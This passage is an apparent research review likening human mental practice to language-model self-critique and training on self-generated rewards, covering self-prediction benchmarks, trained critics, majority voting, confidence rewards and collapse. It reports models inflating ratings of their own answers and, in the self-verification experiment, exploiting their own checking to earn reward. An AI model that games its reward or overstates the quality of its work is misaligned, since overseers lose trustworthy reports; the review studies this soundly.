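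Leaving out a source of error makes every attempt look better, which could explain the dart results. Imprecision alone does not explain them, since random errors in the predictions would scatter the imagined darts more widely and put them further from the bullseye. A colouring study described by Rieger and colleagues fits the first explanation. People imagined finishing a rectangle faster with a thick pen than with a thin one, so they took the tool into account, but they imagined finishing sooner than they really did. Something similar happened when they really coloured without seeing the page.

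Limited attention could explain why people reported fewer command errors in imagined typing than in real typing with the screen covered. It does not explain the darts results well, because people who really threw, and so did not have to imagine the arm movement, were about as optimistic as those who imagined everything.

The effect of wishes is harder to test. Dahm and Rieger doubt that the dart players deliberately improved their reports, but wanting to hit the bullseye could unintentionally influence what they imagined. Motives can certainly affect what people report. In the typing study, the researchers had to exclude participants who had stopped reporting errors so they could finish sooner.

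More realistic imagined errors would not necessarily make mental practice more effective. Dahm and Rieger cite a 1979 study by Finke in which people imagined making specific pointing errors, as if wearing glasses that shifted their view. Their later reaches shifted as they would have after wearing real glasses, so people can apparently learn from imagined errors. But the instructions told them which errors to imagine, and a learner practising alone has no such instructions. Dahm and Rieger also cite golf research by Taylor and Shaw, in which imagining missed putts made performance worse, apparently by reducing people's confidence.

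### Predictions for language models

If self-critique resembles imagery, a model's judgements of its own answers should be somewhat informative but too favourable. The model should also miss errors caused by flaws that affect both its answering and its checking. In the putting example, the golfer whose forward model overestimated how far the ball would roll could not detect the resulting miss by imagining more putts. Similarly, a model that misremembers a theorem may misuse it in an answer and then mark that use as correct when checking.

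The typing results also suggest that a model should find it easier to notice that it has answered the wrong question than that it has carried out a step badly. This prediction is less certain, because an imagined keystroke leaves nothing to look at, whereas a language model can reread every line it has written, even if it is unsure whether the line is correct.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

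Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by asking it what it would do and then comparing its answer with what it does. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem correctly. After the researchers added a short misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the added statement would change their answer.

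A model can score well on such questions without any skill at predicting its own behaviour. If edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it will be right 95% of the time by always answering no. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall frequencies. After this correction, the models they tested still showed some skill, but they were far from perfect, and models that were stronger overall did not always do better.

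Another failure resembles imagining the ideal throw. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its solution to a programming problem would call any of the built-in functions on a list. It reasoned that the standard approach uses one of them and put the probability at 92%, but only one of its five attempts did so. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but the gap is large. The prediction described a typical program more than what this model tended to write.

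Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three families of open models on the difference between their predictions and their observed behaviour. The models improved, including on some kinds of question they had not been trained on. The gains did not seem to depend consistently on special access to their own workings, since a model can also learn general facts about how language models behave. Simulation is similarly hard to separate from general knowledge in the dart experiments. Whatever its source, the judgement can still be useful in both cases if it distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

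### When self-critique raises accuracy

Self-critique can lower a model's accuracy even if it finds many real mistakes, because it may also lead the model to change correct answers. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and self-critique fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it fixes 9 of the 30 wrong ones and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, so accuracy rises to 72%. If the model had started at 90%, self-critique with the same rates would fix 3 answers and spoil 9, and accuracy would fall to 84%.

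In general, if a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled:

new accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)r is greater than as, which means:

a < r / (r + s)

If the critic repairs wrong answers at a rate (r) of 0.3 and spoils right ones at a rate (s) of 0.1, self-critique breaks even when the model's initial accuracy is 75%. The required ratio of r to s rises with accuracy. It must be more than 9 at 90% accuracy and more than 99 at 99%.

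If the two rates stayed the same, repeating the critique would bring both models to the break-even point.

| Rounds of critique | Starting at 70% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

The imagined putts also converged on one force, whatever force the golfer chose first. In practice, the rates would change from round to round, because a critic that has missed a mistake once is likely to miss it again.

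The calculation also shows why it matters whether the model can detect wrong answers. Suppose the critic above repairs 30% of wrong answers because it rejects 60% of them and half the rewrites are right. It spoils 10% of right answers because it rejects 20% of them and half the rewrites are wrong. If the model instead rewrote only the answers that an answer key showed to be wrong, and still got half the rewrites right, accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%, or from 90% to 95%. An experiment that stops revising as soon as an answer matches the key will therefore show a gain even if the model cannot detect its own mistakes.

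### Self-critique without training

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own output. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, describe it as an early attempt at self-improvement. They report that Huang and colleagues (2023) and Kamoi and colleagues (2024) found such methods weak at reasoning, because models rarely fixed their own errors without external feedback. They also cite a 2024 study of reasoning and planning by Stechly and colleagues as evidence that shallow critiques limit these methods.

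Loops of criticism and revision have since contributed to much stronger results. Wu and Raghunathan credit them with recent breakthroughs in research mathematics and on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But these results alone don't show how much of the success comes from good criticism and how much from making many attempts.

Wu and Raghunathan examined the critic more closely, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model writes a solution, and a critic (the same model with different instructions) accepts or rejects it and explains why. If the critic rejects the solution, the model revises it, and the process repeats for up to twenty rounds or until the critic accepts. The researchers sorted mathematics problems into a "Hardest" set, which the model had not solved in 32 attempts, and a "Hard" set, which it had solved in fewer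 than a fifth of those attempts. They tested about 150 problems from each set.

With an untrained critic, accuracy soon stopped rising, but the critic's scores for the solutions kept going up. This is the clearest match with imagery in these experiments, because the model was raising its own ratings of its answers, much as someone might adjust an imagined dart until it hit the bullseye. Wu and Raghunathan also cite work by Dang and colleagues (2026) in which repeated revision settled on plausible but wrong solutions.

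The untrained critic was almost useless on science questions. Accuracy on the Hard set was 11.5% without critique and 11.4% with it. This is a poor result because, by the break-even condition, when a model gets so few questions right, a critic can ruin right answers at seven times the rate it fixes wrong ones and still raise accuracy. If this critic ruined 10% of the right answers over the whole loop, it fixed only about 1% of the wrong ones. Alternatively, it may have left nearly all the answers unchanged.

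The results in mathematics were better. On the Hard set, accuracy reached 20.6% with the untrained critic, somewhat above the accuracy level the researchers had used to select the problems. A version of the model that had already trained on verifiable rewards improved from 23.7% to 30.4% over twenty rounds, averaged over both sets, without reference solutions. A model's judgement of its own answers can therefore be useful even when it is too favourable.

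In another test, the researchers used the answer key to decide which solutions to reject, so the critic only had to explain what was wrong. On Hard problems, the untrained critic's explanations raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with only telling the model that its solution appeared to be incorrect. The model's own diagnosis therefore helped once it knew it had made a mistake, and much of its difficulty lay in recognising its mistakes.

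### Training a critic with reference solutions

Researchers can also train models to correct themselves. Wu and Raghunathan mention earlier methods that trained a model on examples of corrections or rewarded it over several rounds of revision. A critic can learn from an answer key whether a solution is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed. Wu and Raghunathan's own method, Self-Trained Verification, gets that information from a reference solution.

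The method uses the same model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem, the attempted solution and a correct reference solution. The student sees only the problem and the attempt. It is much easier to find a flaw by comparing an attempt with a correct solution than by looking at the attempt alone, so the teacher gives better criticism even though it is no more capable than the student. Training then makes the student's criticism more like the teacher's:

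loss = D(student's feedback, teacher's feedback) + λ × loss from wrong verdicts

Here D measures how far apart the two sets of feedback probabilities are. λ sets the weight of the second part, which trains the critic to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The student writes its own criticism during training, and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it. After training, the critic works without reference solutions.

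These are the results on science questions that neither critic had a key for during the test:

| Method | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no critique | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained self-critique | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Critic after Self-Trained Verification | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The gain in mathematics was smaller. Accuracy on the Hard set was 27.4% with the trained critic and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the Hardest set, it was 5.5% with the trained critic. The paper's summary that the method "roughly doubles accuracy on hard math" therefore describes the best case. Wu and Raghunathan also point out that the small model with its trained critic did better on the Hard set than Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, which scored 17.8%. But the larger model answered without revision, and the small model scored higher than it even with the untrained critic.

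Simpler kinds of training were much less effective. Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Training it to copy the teacher's written criticism did not help, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to the student never practising on its own text. Adding a reward from GPT-5.2, which graded the quality of the feedback, had little effect.

The trained critic was also less likely to accept bad answers. When the two critics accepted the same share of solutions, the ones the trained critic accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. The critic could also be smaller than the model writing the answers. A trained critic with half as many parameters scored 26.4% on the Hard set, almost as high as the full-sized one.

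The model is "self-trained" in the sense that it acts as its own teacher, but the training still uses outside information, namely reference solutions for the criticism and known answers for the verdicts. In the putting example, this would be like improving the golfer's forward model with real putts before the golfer goes back to imagining them. The method is good evidence that better judgement makes self-critique more useful, but it does not show that a model can acquire that judgement by itself.

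Qwen3-8B is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may find errors that this one misses, so the failure of its untrained critic does not show that language models in general would fail.

### Training the model that writes the answers

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that writes the solutions, starting from the version that had stopped improving on verifiable rewards. During this training, it revised its solutions in response to a critic, and an answer key determined the reward for the final version. Accuracy averaged over both sets of mathematics problems was as follows:

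| Training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own untrained criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The first answers improved even though the model had no critic when it wrote them. About four-fifths of that improvement appeared without a trained critic, so the model seems to have learned a good deal from trying to act on its own imperfect criticism. Extending the ordinary training without criticism brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan say in one place that this comparison used the same number of training steps and in another that it used the same amount of computing. The two may differ, since a loop of criticism and revision produces more text at each step.

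The version with untrained criticism was never given a reference solution, but its reward still depended on the answer key. If a bad critique led to a wrong final answer, the reward was low, and training made that kind of revision less likely. The critic could be too generous, then, without training the model to prefer wrong answers. This protection disappears when the model's own judgement also determines the reward.

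Training can also affect whether a model is able to use criticism. Wu and Raghunathan compared revising one answer with drawing several fresh answers and picking one that the critic accepted, with the same amount of computing for each. Revision did better for the original model and for the one that had practised responding to criticism, but not for the one that had trained only to get its first answer right.

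### Shared errors and different kinds of error

The critic finds more flaws when it sees a reference solution, which fits the idea of shared errors. Whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right. But a simpler explanation is that flaws are hard to find without help, whichever model made them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give a critic its own wrong answers and those of an unrelated model, matched for how hard they are for other critics to detect. If errors are shared, the critic should miss more of its own.

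The closest comparison in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments does not support the idea. The model trained on verifiable rewards was slightly better at judging its own solutions than the original Qwen3-8B was. However, it was also more capable, and the two models probably shared many errors because they came from the same base model.

Their main results also do not show which kinds of error the critics found. Wu and Raghunathan mention flaws such as a missed special case and a theorem applied where its conditions do not hold, but they measure overall accuracy. These experiments therefore do not test the prediction from typing. Testing it would require sorting wrong answers by whether the model had misunderstood the question, chosen a bad method or carried out a step incorrectly, and then measuring how often the critic rejected each kind. The critic would also have to judge correct answers, because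 one that rejected everything would appear to detect every kind of error.

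## Training on self-generated rewards

Research on mental practice suggests four predictions for a model whose own judgement sets the reward. Gains should come early, because the model can quickly learn to give answers it judges to be good. They should depend on what it can already do, just as people who could not spread their toes learned nothing from imagining the movement. Training should help the model use its existing skills more than it teaches new ones. Finally, improvement should level off, as it did in the putting example once every imagined putt reached the hole.

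### Votes, confidence and verdicts

The majority-vote reward is 1 for an attempt that matches the model's most frequent answer and 0 for any other. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this reward for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

Confidence rewards need only one attempt, because they come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four of them. For an answer of n tokens, the formulas are:

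| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n |
| Token-level entropy | −(H₁ + … + Hₙ) / n |
| Self-certainty | (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / n |

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for all tokens at that position, which is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. D measures how far those probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. None of these depends on whether the answer is right.

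Researchers disagree about whether to reward a model's confidence. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe two views. Some researchers favor rewarding confidence because they think models already have most of the knowledge they need and make mistakes mainly because they are uncertain which token to choose. Others think that raising confidence makes a model stop exploring too soon, so they reward it for departing from its usual answers.

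A model can also judge its own responses, an approach Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). As Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them and trains on its own scores. The improved model then writes and scores the next batch. This works for tasks with no final answer to vote on, such as writing an essay, but it introduces the judge's biases. According to Pan and colleagues, AI judges are known to favour their own text and to give verdicts that depend on the order of the answers.

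Some systems write their own problems. He and colleagues describe R-Zero (2025), in which one model proposes problems and another learns to solve them through majority voting. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repetition. This should keep the problems hard but solvable. But the solver may also be half confident because a problem is ambiguous or has a tempting wrong answer, and without an outside check, neither model can distinguish such problems from suitably hard ones.

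### How voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues show mathematically why majority voting makes a model more certain of its most frequent answer. They start from a common training objective, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its previous probabilities:

average reward − β × distance from the previous model

The distance is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best compromise, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. That is true only if reward − β × log(new / old) is the same for every answer, which gives:

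new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

The majority answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has 0. Each idealised round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, that is about 2.7. Suppose the majority answer is wrong and starts at 40%, while the right answer starts at 35%:

| Round | Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | All others |
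|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the 40% answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that was right 93% of the time. A lead of five percentage points determines which answer this process, called sharpening, reinforces.

A real update moves only part of the way towards this ideal. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% if the same answer wins every vote and each update increases its share by at least some minimum fraction of the idealised step. The solutions that lead to the winning answer keep their probabilities relative to one another, so the proof describes no improvement in the reasoning itself.

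The paper tests these assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The answer that was most frequent at the start had between 7% and 15% of the votes. It stayed the most frequent throughout and had at least 98.5% after 50 updates. The proof for the confidence rewards is only a sketch, and self-certainty needs a separate argument. Most of the training runs also had no distance penalty, so the theorem predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

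### A guarantee of confidence

Fu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about self-rewarding models. Their theory replaces the judge's score with the log-probability of the whole response, which makes it a theory of confidence rewards. They prove an upper limit on the share of prompts for which the trained model is still unsure of its own favourite response. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to:

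1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

n is the number of examples per round, and T is the number of rounds. The model counts as sure when its most likely response has a probability above 1 − δ. κ₀ measures the starting model's uncertainty as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. c is the lowest probability that any most likely response has at any point, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a most likely response and the next most likely one.

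The last term shrinks rapidly with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. However, c includes the starting model's lowest confidence, so √κ₀ is at most 1/√c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the remaining one, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit.

The result also requires that c and γ stay above zero throughout training and that the network can represent the ideal trained model. For long responses, c is tiny. For example, if a model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in a trillion. The limit would then be informative only with more than a hundred billion examples per round.

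Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its top-ranked response. A model that gave a wrong answer to every question with full confidence would still satisfy the theorem's guarantee. Experiments are more encouraging. Fu and colleagues cite several in which self-rewarding models improved quickly and then plateaued, as the imagery findings would suggest.

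### Early gains and where they come from

Test-time training has produced some of the largest gains from self-generated rewards. Zuo and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times for the vote, then trained it on half of those answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

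| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of these tests also improved its scores on the others, so the model had done more than settle on an answer to each question it trained on.

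Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, give reason to doubt that the votes caused most of these gains. They trained the same Qwen model with several rewards, including some that were useless or wrong. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
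| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (half of all answers, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward is a control, like a group that does no mental practice. In the revised imagery meta-analysis, people who did not practise improved nearly half as much as those who practised mentally. Here, the random reward produced a gain about four-fifths as large as majority voting did. Only the remaining 5.7 points of majority voting's gain can be due to the content of the votes.

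Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code while solving problems, although it cannot run the code. It used code in about 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with false rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. More frequent use of code can therefore explain only about half of the gain from random rewards, unless training also improved the code.

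According to a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but because the limit restricts increases in unlikely tokens more, they can leave a small net push towards what the model already tends to write.

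*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during its original training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that false rewards can help even without contamination, and that making a model more certain is not enough to improve it. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and limits.

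The results are less ambiguous on AIME 2025, whose problems were too new for any of the models to have seen. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Early gains occur, but they are weak evidence that a model has learned from its own judgement. They are also less general than the test-time results suggest. Shao and colleagues tried test-time training on ten models and found strong gains in the Qwen family but often none in Meta's Llama or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. This conflicts with the Llama gains that Zuo and colleagues report, and it is unclear why.

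### What the model needs beforehand

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for the conditions that make self-generated rewards work. They used 1,024 training problems and left out any that a model solved in all or none of sixteen attempts. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both mathematics and science. Its makers had added a trillion tokens of mathematical text to its original training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 updates. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

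The models that failed still gave varied answers. Llama's answers varied more than Qwen's, but its written reasoning was less likely to support its final answer, even when that answer was right. Rahman and colleagues think such models memorise answers during training instead of learning methods they can use elsewhere. Another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, so this measure depends on that model's reliability.

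The researchers then tested whether they could supply the missing ability. They trained some copies of a small Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then showed every copy solutions to 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final write-up. Majority voting produced substantial gains in the copies that had seen the reasoning, especially those also trained on the mathematical text. It did not work for copies that had seen only the write-ups, even after the extra mathematical training.

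This is better evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways, but it comes from only one small model and one subject. The full reasoning also contained about four times as many tokens as the write-ups, so the amount of text may have contributed.

He et al. similarly found that, among seven models, those that lasted longer in majority-vote training before collapsing also gained more from training with an answer key. Short runs that end in collapse can therefore help developers choose a model to train. These runs used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models with the key.

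Mental practice and self-generated rewards are most alike in how they depend on existing ability. The prediction also included the claim that, once a learner has the basic skill, more ability need not bring a larger benefit, and the evidence on this is mixed. Zuo and colleagues found that larger Qwen models gained more, but He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

### Existing skill or new skill

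To see what training changes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. Before and after training, they checked the model's answer when it always picked the most likely next token. For 22 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

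Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right, even as it became more certain of a mistake on the problem it was practising. However, the same two problems had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier runs. The model may already have been close to solving them, so these results are weak evidence of how often this happens.

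The strongest evidence for new ability comes from comparing a trained model with its own majority vote before training. If training only made the model's most common answers more frequent, a single answer from the trained model should be no more accurate than that vote. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority vote over 1,024 answers scored 50.8% before training, and single answers scored 68.1% after it. These figures come from He and colleagues, who label them AIME 2024 results. The label is probably a mistake, because the score after training matches the AMC result of Zuo and colleagues.

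One reason is that the votes can improve. Zuo and colleagues tracked a smaller Qwen model and found that its majority answers became more accurate during training. The golfer's forward model in the putting example could not improve during imagery, but a language model uses the same parameters to answer and to vote, so practice on one question can change its vote on another.

It is too early to call this a new skill, since random rewards also greatly improve this Qwen model. Better use of existing skill explains most of the results, but the limit is less strict than the sharpening theorem suggests, and it is strictest for answers the model rarely gives. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right answer to a complex problem is often not the most frequent one, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates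 how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round. Researchers still have no general way to tell in advance which votes to trust, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026).

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with an answer key and once with majority voting over eight answers. At first, voting matched or beat the answer key on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, because the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other.

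The researchers tried to prevent this by varying four training settings for each of the five rewards. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

Voting over more answers made training less stable. The model collapsed within 180 updates with 32 answers per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 updates.

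The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty failed gradually. With the probability reward, answers became too short, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over tokens, but they led the model to repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the average log-probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 have an average of −0.69. Adding 90 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises it to −0.08, although the answer is no better.

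Sharpening alone does not explain the collapse. If the majority answer is right on 60 of 100 problems and keeps winning every vote, the model's accuracy should level off at 60%. But in the comparison of seven models, He and colleagues defined collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of attempts would have earned a reward if graded against an answer key. To reach that point, a model has to settle on wrong answers to almost every problem, including those it used to get right. The winning answers must have changed, which contradicts an assumption of the theorem.

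Such changes are possible because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. In one pass through 17,000 problems, the model practises each problem only once, so most of the change in its answer to any one problem comes from training on the others. The theorem models each problem separately and does not include this effect.

### Small sets of problems

The model's stability depended on the number of different problems it was trained on. He and his colleagues trained the same model on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each time. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starting points and got the same result each time.

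The model practised each problem 600 times in the run with 32 problems and about once in the run with the largest set, so too much repetition of the same problem cannot be the cause of the collapse. He et al. think that a small set leads the model to memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model's probabilities about twice as far from the original model's as training on 32 did.

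Training on a small set of problems was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 updates, all 32 majority answers were still wrong, yet the model's scores on two competition tests had improved. As with the random rewards, the content of the reward cannot explain the gain.

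Test-time training is a relatively safe use of majority voting because tests are usually small. When He et al. trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, its accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. When they used 17,000 problems, its accuracy rose and then collapsed.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. The main experiments use one with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest has 8 billion, so the number of problems or updates that leads to collapse could be very different in a leading model.

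The prediction of a plateau therefore holds for small sets of problems but not for large ones. The small sets are also more like the imagery experiments, in which people usually rehearse a single putt, throw or key sequence. None of those experiments found a collapse, so someone who relied on them would have expected a long training run to waste computing time but not to destroy earlier gains.

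## Adding outside checks to language-model training

In the putting example, more imagery could not remove the last 1.67 m of the golfer's error, but a single real putt halved the bias in the forward model. If language models behave similarly, checking a small share of their answers should correct the bias in their self-generated rewards. Training on a mixture of checked and unchecked problems might then work about as well as checking them all.

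There is reason to doubt this, because a language model's mistakes in geometry may be unrelated to its mistakes in probability. Checking one kind would then do little to correct the other. The golfer's bias, by contrast, was one number, so a real putt at one distance improved the predictions for every other distance.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Arithmetic is enough to test a proposed formula for an integral, even though finding the formula can take ingenuity. Suppose a model is asked to integrate x cos x and proposes x sin x + cos x. If the proposal is right, its slope at every point equals x cos x. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the proposal rises from 1.37636 to 1.38716, a slope of 0.540, which matches the value of x cos x at x = 1. If the model had made a sign error and proposed x sin x − cos x, the slope would be 2.22.

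The test needs no answer key, because the question contains everything needed to check an answer. He and colleagues describe LADDER, a 2025 system that trains a model on integrals using numerical tests at sampled points. The choice of points matters. At x = 0, the correct formula and the one with the sign error both have a slope of zero, so both would pass a test at that point alone.

Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. It means an outside check needs little computation, but it might also help a model that has no outside check and does the arithmetic itself.

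He and colleagues tested this possibility with Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 53, one solution is 4 × 7 + 25. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. After the model wrote an expression, the researchers prompted the same model to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. They used its answer as the reward. They compared this method with the trajectory-level entropy reward and with a program that calculated each expression's true value.

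Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward. After about 200 updates, the rewards matched the truth less often, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checking. The match rate then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. That rise is better evidence than the match rate that the model was learning to solve the puzzles, since a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time if 70% of the expressions are correct.

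The model also had to be able to follow the checking instructions. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% accuracy and rose to more than 80%. It improved with either of two checking prompts, while the base model improved with only one.

Self-verification is a self-generated reward, since the model does the checking and nothing outside it corrects a wrong verdict. However, He and colleagues classify it as external because checking an expression is a separate, easier task than finding one. The experiment is evidence that self-generated rewards work better when judging is much easier than answering, as the putting example suggests.

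### What the model supplies and what comes from outside

Training with a real outside check still leaves much of the work to the model. The division depends on the kind of check:

| Outside evidence | What the model generates | What it does not generate |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Solutions | The problems and their answers |
| Program runs | Solutions, and sometimes the programs and inputs | The result of running a program |
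| Proof checkers | Proofs, and sometimes the formal statements | The checker's verdict and, usually, the original problems |
| Unlabelled text | Reasoning and predictions about the text | The text |

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on problems it wrote itself and used the programming language Python to check its answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. In the last case, it sees only half of the examples, and its program must also work on the others.

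The model earns 1 for a correct solution. For writing a task, it earns:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore receives a reward of 0.75, while an impossible task receives zero. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python code, so a wrong answer receives no reward even if most attempts agree on it. R-Zero, in which one model writes problems for another, treats the majority answer as correct.

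Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests. The trained model's combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But three models trained on human-written mathematics problems did better in mathematics, with the best scoring 45.8%. The gain also depended on the starting model, with the combined average rising by 13.2 points for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters but only 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

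"Zero data" means that people wrote no problems or answers for this stage of training, apart from one trivial program to start the process. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, and the researchers had designed the three kinds of task. Running the programs in Python provided new information about what each one does, so the training is more like physical practice on exercises the learner invented than like imagery.

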